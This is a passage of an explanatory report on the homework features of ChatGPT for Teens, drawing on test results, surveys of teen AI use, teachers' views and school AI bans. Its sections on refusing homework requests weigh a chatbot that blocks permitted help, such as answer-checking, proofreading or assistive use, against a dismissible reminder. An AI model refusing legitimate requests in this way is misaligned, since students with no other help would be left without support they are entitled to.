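OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment before publication, and Common Sense Media made the corrections it thought were warranted. OpenAI reportedly defended its approach to homework by saying that the pop-up with "Show me the answer" gives teenagers agency over how they learn.

That is reasonable for a 17-year-old who has turned on Study Mode for herself. But Common Sense Media argues that a student whose assignment is due in 15 minutes will use the option to avoid learning anything. Students can also misjudge what helps them, as the undergraduates in Roediger and Karpicke's study did.

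The argument from agency is weakest during Study Hours that a parent has set. The parent has used a control that OpenAI provided to make a decision about the evening, and the pop-up offers the child a way to reverse it. OpenAI may think the teenager's choice should prevail over the parent's here. It could defend that position, but it would have to explain it to the parents who use the control.

OpenAI also had serious concerns about the method, "especially around parental notifications", its spokesperson Eric Porterfield told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). He said that a link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes several hours to become active, and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had passed that point and still sent no alerts.

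The dispute over the alerts has little bearing on the homework results, whoever is right. The homework reminder doesn't need a linked parent, and half of the 80 runs came from an account that had none. Study Hours need a link only when a parent sets them, as on the 13-year-old's account, and they were clearly working there because the testers' chats opened in Study Mode. Porterfield's "especially" could mean there were other complaints, but neither NPR's report nor the assessment includes one about the homework tests.

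### What Common Sense Media wants changed

The group wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the announced protections work. Under the heading "Make Study mode mean Study mode", it also asks OpenAI to remove "Show me the answer" whenever Study Mode is on and to enforce a parent's Study Hours so that the student can't leave them.

The two requests depend on each other. If OpenAI only removed the answer option, a student who wanted the answer would leave Study Mode for ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment the testers gave it. She would probably be worse off, since Study Mode at least lets her turn to a tutor if she changes her mind. Enforcing Study Hours while keeping the option would achieve little, because she could still get the finished work without leaving Study Mode.

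Doing both would come much closer to the refusal that the headlines described, at least during the hours a parent chooses. It would also deny a full solution to a beginner who has tried and failed, a case that Common Sense Media doesn't address. Requiring an attempt before the option appears would meet most of the group's concern without leaving the beginner stuck.

The group also asks OpenAI to give independent researchers access to its products before and after release, along with data for building better assessments. This may be its most useful request for homework, because outsiders can test what ChatGPT does when a student ignores the reminder, but they need OpenAI's data to find out how many students ignore it.

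The only documented change OpenAI has made in response to the review is to a help page, which now explains that linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can start. Common Sense Media records no fix to the homework features and no retest of them. Its figures also soon became outdated, because OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6 on the day the assessment came out.

A retest would be easy. Someone could send the same two assignments, and preferably twenty others, from a teenager's account and an adult's on the same day. This would combine the institute's repeated runs with Nelken-Zitser's side-by-side comparison, and the same-day timing would avoid confusing a model update with the effect of the teen settings. Adding some requests from students who had already done the work would show how often the reminder interrupts them unnecessarily.

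## Surveys of homework use and of students without help at home

Before ChatGPT for Teens existed, 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, according to *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some of it and 23% did a little.

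The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 13% of teens told Pew they used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and 26% did in 2024. Use has clearly grown, but part of the jump to 54% is probably due to a change in the question, because the earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT.

Two Common Sense Media surveys found higher figures than Pew's. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% used AI and that 85% of those users used it for schoolwork, or about 73% of the whole group. *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) surveyed 1,017 teenagers in April and May and put the share at 70%. Both surveys covered AI tools in general, including writing assistants such as Grammarly, so they would have given higher figures than Pew's even if use had not changed over the winter.

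Young people most often named ChatGPT as their main tool (40%), followed by Google's AI products (24%). A student who dislikes ChatGPT's homework reminder therefore has a familiar alternative. In Common Sense Media's tests, AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google Search, completed every homework assignment it received.

### Shortcuts and studying

Many teenagers use AI both to avoid work and to check it. Among those who used it for schoolwork in the spring survey, 63% got answers from it and used them in at least one of three ways: 35% improved the answer using what they knew, 31% rewrote it to sound like themselves, and 25% used it unchanged. But 77% used AI without asking for a direct answer, for example to get started or to get feedback on a draft. The two shares total 140%, so at least 40% of these teenagers did both.

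The 25% who used answers unchanged are about 18% of all teenagers. The true share may be higher, since some won't admit it even in an anonymous survey. In Pew's survey, 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, although they were guessing about other people.

In the spring survey, 43% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork checked their answers with it after finishing an assignment, so the homework reminder could mistakenly appear for many students who are only checking their own work.

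### Heavier use in poorer households

Teenagers from poorer families rely more on chatbots for schoolwork. McClain and colleagues found that 20% of teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in households between $30,000 and $75,000 and 7% in households above $75,000. The share was 18% among Black teenagers, 16% among Hispanic teenagers and 6% among White teenagers. Pew's report doesn't break the answers down by parents' education.

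The Common Sense Media census found similar differences by race. Among young people who used AI, 55% of Latino, 53% of Black and 44% of White youth used it for schoolwork at least weekly. Yet young people in richer and poorer households were about equally likely to use AI. The gap Pew found is therefore more likely to come from how much students depend on chatbots than from whether they have access to one.

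That dependence could come from having nobody to ask at home, but it could also come from harder homework, weaker earlier schooling or less time to do the work. Pew didn't ask teenagers for their reasons.

Internationally, the pattern is reversed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds with a questionnaire about their lives. The OECD found that 46% of students in member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn in PISA 2025. Students who never used AI for schoolwork tended to come from disadvantaged families, and frequent users from advantaged ones, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

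Both results can be right, because PISA measures how often students use AI, while Pew's income figures concern how much of their schoolwork they do with it. A student who asks one question every evening uses AI often but still does most of her own homework. Access may also be more unequal in some other countries than in the United States. The OECD suggests that a lack of devices, stable connections or paid AI tools may hold disadvantaged students back.

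### Who gets help at home

Many American high school students get little or no help with homework from their families. In 2019, 24% of those who did homework got no help from any adult in the household, and another 44% got help less than once a week, according to *Percentage of elementary and secondary school students who do homework*, a table from the US National Center for Education Statistics. Among children up to grade 8, fewer than 5% got no help.

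High school students in poor families were only slightly more likely to get no help with homework (27%) than those whose families were neither poor nor near-poor (23%). That gap is small enough to be sampling error, but the 2016 gap, 30% against 22%, is harder to attribute to chance. Poor students were also more likely to get help at least once a week (about 40% against 31%).

A student who gets no help with homework may not need any. In 2019, 27% of students taking Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes for high school students) got no help, compared with 22% of other students. The survey also measured how often parents helped but not how well, and a parent who helps every week may still be unable to explain a quadratic equation. These figures therefore don't show how many students need help that nobody at home can give.

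PISA has more recent figures on parents' interest in their children's school day, a kind of support that doesn't require understanding the homework. In 2022, 77% of students in OECD countries said their parents asked at least once a week what they had done at school that day, and by 2025 this had fallen to 71%. Overall family support fell most noticeably among boys and disadvantaged students. Students whose parents took an interest in their day-to-day learning tended to score higher in science, even after the OECD allowed for family background.

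### Tutors, schools and devices

In PISA 2025, 27% of students in OECD countries had individual in-person tutoring in science, 30% had group tutoring and 37% used recorded lessons or online platforms. Advantaged students were more likely to have some kind of instruction outside ordinary lessons, both on average and in half of the countries with data. These figures include sessions run by schools as well as lessons elsewhere, so they don't show which students can pay for a private tutor.

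Schools provide some of what is missing at home. Many offer a room for homework, but fewer offer help from staff or other students. Neither is much use to a student who gets stuck late in the evening.

A student without help at home also needs a device to use AI. Among young people who used AI in the Common Sense Media census, 78% used it on their own phone, computer or tablet, 44% on a school device and 26% on a shared family device. Among users aged 16 and 17, 94% had their own device. These shares leave out young people who don't use AI, some of whom may not have a device.

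Depending on someone else's device can affect which chatbot a student gets. In the spring survey, 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had found a tool blocked on a school network or school-issued device. Of those, 59% switched to a personal device. A student whose only computer belongs to the school can't do that, and if the school blocks ChatGPT, she loses access to Study Mode as well as to finished essays. On a shared family computer, she may use a parent's account, which would give her the adult version without the homework reminder.

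### Gibson's case for a guiding chatbot

Racquel Gibson, the Miami maths teacher, argues that AI "with the right guardrails" can help fill the gap for students with nobody to ask at home. She thinks tools like the homework reminder can guide students through their mistakes and build their confidence rather than "simply hand them an answer". She believes this support can make a real difference for "students who want to succeed but don't always know how to move forward".

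OpenAI published Gibson's statement in its launch announcement, and TechRadar later used her opening words as a headline. Gibson may well believe what she said, but OpenAI chose which teacher to quote and doesn't mention whether she had used the reminder with her students. She knows the problem and her argument is plausible, but press coverage that repeats her statement adds no evidence that the product solves the problem.

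The argument has considerable merit. At 10:30 at night, a student whose father is an engineer can ask him why her answer is wrong, while her classmate may have only the textbook. A chatbot is worth more to the classmate because she has no better help available. It has a free plan and is available at any hour. The classmate can ask it the same question five times without embarrassment, or ask for the explanation in another language if her family doesn't speak English at home.

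Gibson's claim is also narrower than the headline. She describes students who want to succeed and a tutor that guides them. The reminder only offers that guidance, so a tired student who mainly wants to finish can decline it.

### When the hints fail

Guidance from a chatbot can leave a student stuck. Some students can then ask a parent, but a student with no other help can only ask the chatbot again. If it keeps asking questions she can't answer, she may not learn anything.

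The invented values used earlier for the assistance dilemma can show how much this matters. Solving a problem after a hint was worth 1 unit of learning, studying a full solution straight away 0.6, getting the solution after a failed attempt 0.5, and staying stuck 0.1. Suppose hints work half the time and a parent's explanation is worth 0.5 units.

| What the student has | Nobody at home can help | A parent can explain |
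|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hints only | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A full solution straight away | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hints, then the solution if they fail | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Gibson is right about the first two rows. Hints add 0.45 for the student without help and only 0.25 for the student with a parent to help. But if the chatbot gives only hints, the student without help would learn slightly more from reading a solution, while the student with a parent's help is better off with the hints. A strict refusal to give answers would therefore suit the family that needs the chatbot least. If the chatbot explains the solution after the hints fail, both students do equally well.

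These values rest on the assumption that both students benefit equally from hints, which may overstate how much guidance helps. In PISA 2025, students from the most advantaged quarter of families scored 85 points higher in science than those from the least advantaged quarter, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD counts a 28-point fall in reading scores as about a year and a half of learning. If a point in science represents roughly as much learning as a point in reading, the gap is more than four years.

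Students need to know enough to answer guiding questions, and beginners often learn more from worked solutions. If hints worked only 30% of the time for the student without help at home, hints alone would be worth 0.37 to her. Hints followed by a solution would be worth 0.65, still slightly more than an immediate solution. This objection is therefore much stronger against withholding answers indefinitely than against asking for one honest attempt.

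Some students without help at home are strong students, as the Advanced Placement figures suggest, and guidance may suit them very well. The difficulty is greatest for a student who is behind and has no help at home. ChatGPT will let her see the answer, but she can ask for it before trying the problem, and no adult is there to suggest that she try first.

A student without help at home also has nobody there to notice when the chatbot is wrong. Only 35% of the young people in the Common Sense Media census knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Schools could teach students to check, and about six in ten students in OECD countries reported that a lesson had asked them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Disadvantaged students were less likely to have had such a lesson.

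K-12 Dive, an education news site, quoted a broader objection from Jonathan Seiden, who studies early childhood policy at Vanderbilt University. He warned that technologies like AI tutoring are not "substitutes for family support for learning at home". He is surely right about a parent's interest and encouragement, but the objection is less persuasive for algebra, where many parents can't help and a correct explanation from a chatbot may be the best one available that evening.

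### Study Hours and involved parents

Some of the homework features work best for families that already pay attention to their teenager's chatbot use. To set Study Hours, a parent has to know that the teenager uses ChatGPT and then link their accounts. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their own teenager did, and 28% weren't sure.

Parents with household incomes of $75,000 or more were also more likely to have talked to their teenager about chatbots than those with incomes under $30,000 (56% versus 43%). Pew didn't ask whether parents had linked accounts with their teenager, but a parent who has never talked to them about chatbots is unlikely to have scheduled Study Mode for weekday evenings.

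According to OpenAI's help page, teenagers without a linked parent can set Study Hours themselves. A student who knows she gives in to temptation at nine o'clock might set them at four, when finishing the homework feels less urgent. But she has to find the setting, plan ahead and leave Study Mode on when she is tired, and students who manage all that probably need the schedule less than most.

The homework reminder doesn't depend on a parent or on planning ahead. For a student who has never heard of Study Mode and has no adult to tell her about it, the reminder may be the most useful part of the product, even though she can ignore it.

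### Who accepts a tutor, and who benefits

Few teenagers had chosen a dedicated AI tutor by the spring of 2026. Common Sense Media found that among those who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT and 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo. The 14% figure may understate how many wanted guidance, because a student can turn on Study Mode inside ChatGPT or ask it to explain. The figure also predates the reminder that offers Study Mode, so it doesn't measure how many students accept the offer.

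Students who struggle use AI for schoolwork more often. In the Common Sense Media census, 56% of AI users who found it hard to stay focused on assignments used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of those who didn't. The gap was similar for students who found it hard to keep going with something challenging (55% versus 45%) and for those who found maths hard to learn (55% versus 46%).

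This is encouraging if AI explains the maths to them but worrying if it does the work for them, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two uses. It also doesn't show which came first, since a student who always asks for the answer may find it harder to concentrate without one. Of the students who used AI for homework every day, 28% had difficulty starting or finishing their homework when they couldn't use it.

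Given the choice, 58% of young people would go first to a trusted adult for help with schoolwork and 23% to a chatbot, though the chatbot share rises to 38% among 16- and 17-year-olds. In the spring survey, only 10% of teenagers said they usually turn first to an AI tool when stuck. That survey also offered trying alone or searching the internet as answers, which may explain much of the difference. Teenagers who would prefer to ask an adult but have none available could have chosen another answer in either survey.

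In the OECD results, students who used AI weekly or daily to learn reported seeking help more than non-users did, which suggests that they are often good at getting help already. If the same is true of Study Mode, its most frequent users may be students who also ask their teachers, and it would add to the help they have without reaching students who have none.

Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results on whether stronger or weaker students gain more. Those in Nigeria and Sierra Leone had teachers present, so they can't show how students would manage alone. To test Gibson's claim, researchers would need to find students with nobody to ask at home, give some of them a guiding chatbot for homework, and compare the groups' results on an unassisted test. They would also need a group whose chatbot explains the answer, because otherwise the study would show only whether some help is better than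 none.

### Test scores and heavy AI use

PISA also found lower test scores among the heaviest AI users, and some reports treated this as a sign of harm. Students who never or almost never drafted written assignments with AI scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). That 28-point gap remained after scores were adjusted for family background.

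Experiments with chatbots that give answers make it plausible that relying on AI for drafts lowers scores. But students who were already behind may use AI more because they need it, and adjusting for family background doesn't remove that difference. How students use AI also matters. Those who used it weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as those who never did, while daily and occasional users scored lower.

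Another PISA result shows that such comparisons can mislead. In 20 countries and economies, students at schools where staff helped with homework scored lower in science. The OECD thinks schools may offer this help because their students are struggling. Few people would conclude that teachers should stop helping. If a survey finds low scores among students with an AI tutor, the explanation could be the same.

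Students' own reports don't reliably show whether they have learned. In the spring survey, 66% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork agreed that it helped them understand the work and not just finish it faster, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments. Some must have agreed with both statements, and both may be true. But the students in the Turkish trial who learned less with a chatbot didn't notice, and neither Pew nor Common Sense Media tested teenagers to check their answers.

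## What commentators, teachers and students say about refusing homework requests

Eric Hal Schwartz, a freelance technology writer, made the fullest press argument for a chatbot that holds back on homework in TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help*. Schwartz wrote it in August 2026, weeks before Common Sense Media published its tests. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

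1. General chatbots tend to do too much for the user.
2. Homework is valuable because of the effort a student puts into it.
3. A chatbot that hands over finished work takes that effort away.
4. Therefore, a chatbot that does less of the work is more useful to a teenager who is trying to learn.

The autumn tests support the first premise. Even on teenagers' accounts, ChatGPT completed every assignment when Study Mode was off.

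*A better way for families to use ChatGPT for teens* (Meredith, 2026), a family technology column, cites a study of 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. After they used generative AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they spent 30% less time on homework. Within six months, however, their monthly exam scores were 20% lower, and their university entrance exam scores later fell by about the same amount. The pattern resembles the Turkish results for the chatbot that gave answers. Meredith doesn't explain how the researchers separated the effect of AI from other differences between students, so the Turkish experiment is still the stronger evidence.

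Beginners can learn more from a worked solution than from a long struggle, so effort isn't valuable in itself. Schwartz concludes only that doing slightly less "can occasionally be the more sophisticated feature", and doesn't ask ChatGPT to withhold answers permanently.

### The condition of reliability

Schwartz's condition was that OpenAI make the behaviour reliable. Schwartz wrote that guardrails matter only if they hold up when a determined teenager tests them. ChatGPT for Teens didn't meet that condition in the autumn, when testers could get past the guardrail just by ignoring the reminder.

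Study Mode was also erratic. The education blogger Pedro De Bruyckere pointed to two results in Common Sense Media's assessment. With Study Mode on, the share of assignments that ChatGPT completed in full fell from 70% before the launch to 18% afterwards on the 13-year-old's account, but rose from 0% to 88% on the 17-year-old's. He blamed the "Show me the answer" option and thought it ironic that OpenAI had built a shortcut into a feature meant to discourage shortcuts. Age may not explain the difference between the accounts, as with the figures for how often that option appeared.

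De Bruyckere concluded that Study Mode works, "but only if you want to study". Schwartz's conclusion was also about a teenager who is trying to learn, and such a student can benefit from a tutor even if others can easily avoid it. The tutor's reliability matters more for students who are undecided about studying.

### Headlines that reported a refusal

The headline of Schwartz's TechRadar article described a refusal that the article itself did not. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT for Teens refuses to do kids' homework* (Keverenge, 2026), a launch-day report for the technology site Android Authority, has the same mismatch. In the body of the article, Keverenge wrote only that the reminder "can redirect" students, and left open whether the safeguards would work.

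Other reporters described the product more carefully on the same day. Axios reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the teen version "will steer users toward working through schoolwork", and the Associated Press described homework support "designed to help students learn". They could get this right without testing the product, because OpenAI hadn't promised that it would refuse homework requests.

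A parent who reads only the headlines might conclude that an essay can't have come from ChatGPT. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, worries that OpenAI's marketing gives parents false confidence. On homework, the headlines were more likely to give that false confidence than OpenAI's own wording.

### A principal and a student try it

Weldon's review for EdSurge, an education news site, appeared on 1 September 2026 and describes two people's experiences with the product.

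Laura Yeager, who runs an elementary school in Oklahoma, was the principal who asked for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men* and got questions instead. She thought that highly motivated students could use the tool to challenge their own thinking, and that it could also help students whose parents are at work or don't know the material.

Yet Yeager said she wouldn't use it in class if she were still teaching. "Worksheets don't teach. Teachers do," she told Weldon. She thinks students need to hear another person reason aloud through something difficult and see that people can do so without a computer program.

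Her two opinions are compatible. OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens for use outside the classroom, where there is usually no teacher to listen to. But Yeager's ideal teacher gives "explicit instruction", which means showing students how to do something before asking them to do it. A chatbot that only asks questions skips the demonstration, which beginners seem to need most.

Annie, the 11th-grader from Alabama, valued ChatGPT most for Spanish, because nobody in her family speaks it. She could practise writing and speaking, and ask again when she didn't understand a grammar rule. ChatGPT gave her practice problems and pointed out patterns that helped her remember the rules. She also liked its encouraging tone, which made her less afraid of making mistakes.

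She complained that ChatGPT seemed to stop following her instructions on how to teach her. She might ask for certain sections and a particular style of explanation at the start, but after a long conversation the replies became shorter or no longer followed the format.

Study Mode might drift in the same way, since it also appears to depend on instructions given at the start. According to *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI has admitted that its safety guardrails become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. However, Annie was describing a format she had chosen and didn't report that ChatGPT started giving away answers. A tester could check whether Study Mode drifts by asking for the same solution early in one chat and sixty messages into another.

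Two testers can show that something happens, such as ChatGPT answering a request for a study guide with questions, but not how often it happens. They also can't show whether Annie's Spanish improved, which would take a test. They are unusual users, since Yeager is an adult who was looking for strengths and faults, and Annie wanted to learn Spanish. Weldon doesn't describe either of them asking ChatGPT to finish an assignment, so the review is little help in judging how a refusal would affect a student who did. OpenAI was also still rolling out the teen features when the review came out, so the testers may not have had all of them.

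### Students can go to another chatbot

Yeager doubted that the product would stop anyone who was set on cheating. She said there are many AI programs, and teenagers who want to take shortcuts will find a way. Google's AI Mode is an obvious alternative.

Mark Casto, a chemistry teacher at a Massachusetts high school, argues in Northeastern University's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens* that students who can't use AI in class will use it at home, so teachers should train them to use it well. His students use Google's Gemini to find research topics that are practical in a school. He was excited about ChatGPT for Teens because he already tries to teach students to make quizzes with AI and study from them.

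Even if a refusal drives some students away, it guides more of them than a reminder would as long as the share who stay is larger than the share who would have accepted the reminder. Suppose 100 students ask for finished homework and 15 accept the reminder, the same share that engages with Khan Academy's optional tutor. The other 85 get the finished work. If ChatGPT refused instead and 75 of the 100 left for another chatbot, the remaining 25 would get guidance, 10 more than with the reminder.

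That comparison doesn't account for what happens to students who switch to another chatbot. They may take their honest questions there too, and get used to a chatbot that never suggests studying. OpenAI would also lose them as customers, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer a reminder over a refusal.

Teachers can reduce the problem without help from chatbot companies. Sarah Rothschild, who teaches high school and college students in Maryland, told Northeastern that she now sets more exercises in class and asks to see several drafts of an essay. A student can still get a chatbot to write the drafts, but it takes more work, and Rothschild can compare them with the student's in-class writing. These measures apply equally whether the help comes from ChatGPT, Gemini or a family member.

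Refusing homework requests probably won't end cheating, because students can get answers elsewhere. That is a weaker reason for ChatGPT to do the homework, since some students would keep using ChatGPT after a refusal and some of them would learn more.

### Treating a 17-year-old like a child

OpenAI lists "treat teens like teens" as one of its four commitments for teenage users. This commitment could justify either protecting them from taking shortcuts or trusting them with more decisions.

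The case for trusting students to decide how they use ChatGPT is strongest at 17. Within a year, a 17-year-old may be at university, using ordinary ChatGPT with nobody suggesting that she study. While still at school, she might decide to rush a history worksheet and spend the evening on chemistry, which she needs for her degree. Adults with two deadlines make that kind of choice all the time. If ChatGPT refused to help, OpenAI would be overruling her about her own education.

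But the student's homework also matters to her teacher, who set the worksheet and will use it to judge what the class has understood. Copying can affect classmates too. In an online class, Rothschild has watched students post AI-written comments and others reply with AI-written answers, which leaves anyone who came for a discussion with nobody to talk to.

Students are also poor judges of what helps them learn, and Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media objected to letting "developing learners" choose between an answer and guidance. Their objection is persuasive for a 13-year-old, but for a 17-year-old it has to be weighed against the value of practicing a choice she will soon have to make anyway.

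The charge of paternalism hardly applies to the reminder, since a student can dismiss it in a moment. It does apply to the refusal described in the headlines. It also applies to Common Sense Media's proposal that students shouldn't be able to leave Study Hours set by a parent, although in that case at least the parent, not OpenAI, makes the decision.

A rule that loosens with age might require several attempts from a 13-year-old and only one from a 17-year-old. OpenAI would need to know their ages fairly precisely, but its age prediction only estimates whether someone is under 18. The rule could also take preparation into account. Until September, the Los Angeles school district let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools if they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive.

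### Honest requests for an answer

Students sometimes ask for answers because they want to check work they have done. A student who has solved twenty equations and wants to know which are wrong has already made the effort that Schwartz values. OpenAI's launch announcement gives the example of a teenager using ChatGPT to check their understanding before a test.

Meredith's column says students can also reasonably ask ChatGPT to write practice questions from class notes, find gaps in an outline, suggest competing arguments and sources to investigate, and proofread. She contrasts these requests with asking for the whole essay or problem set, and tells parents not to treat the product as a "childproofed homework machine".

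ChatGPT can meet many of these requests without giving the answer. For example, it can tell a student which line of her working is wrong and leave her to correct it. It should ask to see her working first, because otherwise she could keep guessing numbers until it accepted one.

Proofreading is harder because, although a strong writer needs only a few commas moved, a weak writer may need a change in every sentence, and much of the finished essay would then be ChatGPT's. ChatGPT could instead mark and explain each error and leave the student to correct it. That works well in a writing class but could be a needless obstacle in a lab report, where the teacher is assessing the science.

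Some students need the help to take part at all. A student with a disability may need software to turn her notes into sentences, and one who is still learning English may need a translation. ChatGPT usually can't tell whether a teacher has allowed this help.

These cases are the best argument for using a reminder instead of a refusal. If ChatGPT misjudges an honest student, she can dismiss a reminder with a click, but a refusal leaves her without the help. OpenAI would therefore need a much lower rate of false alarms to justify refusals than to justify reminders, and Common Sense Media's tests didn't measure that rate.

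Requiring an attempt first would avoid some of this difficulty because ChatGPT wouldn't have to guess whether the student was honest. Students could fake attempts, but making up a plausible wrong answer to an equation takes some thought unless they get it from another chatbot.

### Who is responsible for a shortcut

Yeager called the aim of teaching responsible use "noble" but thought OpenAI also wanted to reduce its liability and put some responsibility back on parents and guardians. Keverenge, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI was taking on more of the responsibility so that, for once, parents didn't have the entire burden.

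Each is right about a different feature. The homework reminder is on by default, so OpenAI has taken responsibility for noticing when a student is taking a shortcut, but parents who want Study Hours have to set them up and enforce them. If the essay still gets written, OpenAI can point out that the student had a reminder and that the parent could have used Study Hours.

In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected to relying on parents. He said most never use parental controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. Golin has an interest in stricter rules, but his point fits surveys showing that many parents know little about their teenagers' chatbot use.

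He would rather companies start with the most protective setting and let parents relax it. He was talking about safety and time limits, but the idea would apply easily to homework. OpenAI could turn on Study Hours for every teenager on school nights and let parents who disagreed turn them off. Students whose parents are uninvolved or never find the setting would then get the schedule too, though they could still leave Study Mode.

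A company can take only so much responsibility, because it can't know that a student has a test tomorrow or has already spent three hours on the worksheet, though a parent might. Meredith suggests that parents and teenagers work through a few assignments together and compare what the student already knew with what the chatbot produced. This is good advice for parents with a free evening, but it doesn't help a student whose parent works nights.

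OpenAI could benefit from shifting responsibility and still have built a useful product, so independent checks would be a better way to judge it than OpenAI's motives. Annika Marie Schoene, who researches the safety of AI in health at Northeastern, pointed out that AI companies have no reporting requirements and that outsiders can't verify much of what they claim about critical thinking. Golin similarly complained that there is "no accountability mechanism".

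### Schools that chose a ban

On 2 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's launch, the two largest school districts in the United States took a much stricter course.

New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the city's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons. The city allows exceptions for students with disabilities who use assistive technology, multilingual learners and students in career programmes such as computer science, so even this broad ban allows some honest uses.

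Los Angeles went further, blocking generative AI for students of every age on district-issued devices. The block affects about 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Officials announced it at a meeting, surprising parents and even school board members there. It covers the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policy. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that school board candidates in Chicago were signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

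New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, starts from a similar premise to Schwartz's, that children should "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Schwartz concludes that the chatbot should do less, while Mamdani concludes that young students shouldn't have one at school. He told reporters that he had yet to see a study, other than industry-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students (Fortune, 2026). The trials in these grades give him some support. Google helped run the Sierra Leone trial that raised maths scores, and the largest US trial, in grades 6 to 8, found no overall gain in learning.

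Neither ban does much to limit AI use for homework. Dale reported that Los Angeles can't stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own phones and computers unless they sign in with a district profile. A student there can't open Study Mode on her school laptop but can still get a finished essay on her phone. New York's moratorium mostly covers children too young for ChatGPT for Teens, although some seventh- and eighth-graders are 13 or older.

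Blocking generative AI is difficult even at school. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that it is now part of so many products that a district can't simply switch it off. Google Search, for example, summarises its results with AI by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with those summaries, but a student can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page. Lee thinks in practice the districts are turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems.

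Kelly Clancy, a New York mother who leads a parents' group on AI in schools, called it "a lazy argument" to give up on a ban because AI is everywhere. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. That seems possible, since a district is a large customer and OpenAI wants to sell to schools. A teenager who ignores a reminder doesn't put that pressure on the company. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, also saw a good argument for restrictions, but preferred that schools or communities, rather than very large districts, set them.

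New York still allows some use of chatbots that guide students. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots, one of which uses Edia, a maths tool that coaches students step by step and asks them to explain their reasoning. Study Mode works in a similar way. But the city limits Edia to 20 minutes a week and requires a trained teacher to supervise directly, so an adult is present if a student tries to skip the reasoning.

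A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations for later years. The coalition will learn more about homework if it also asks what students in both groups do with AI at home, and tests what they have learned without letting them use AI during the test.
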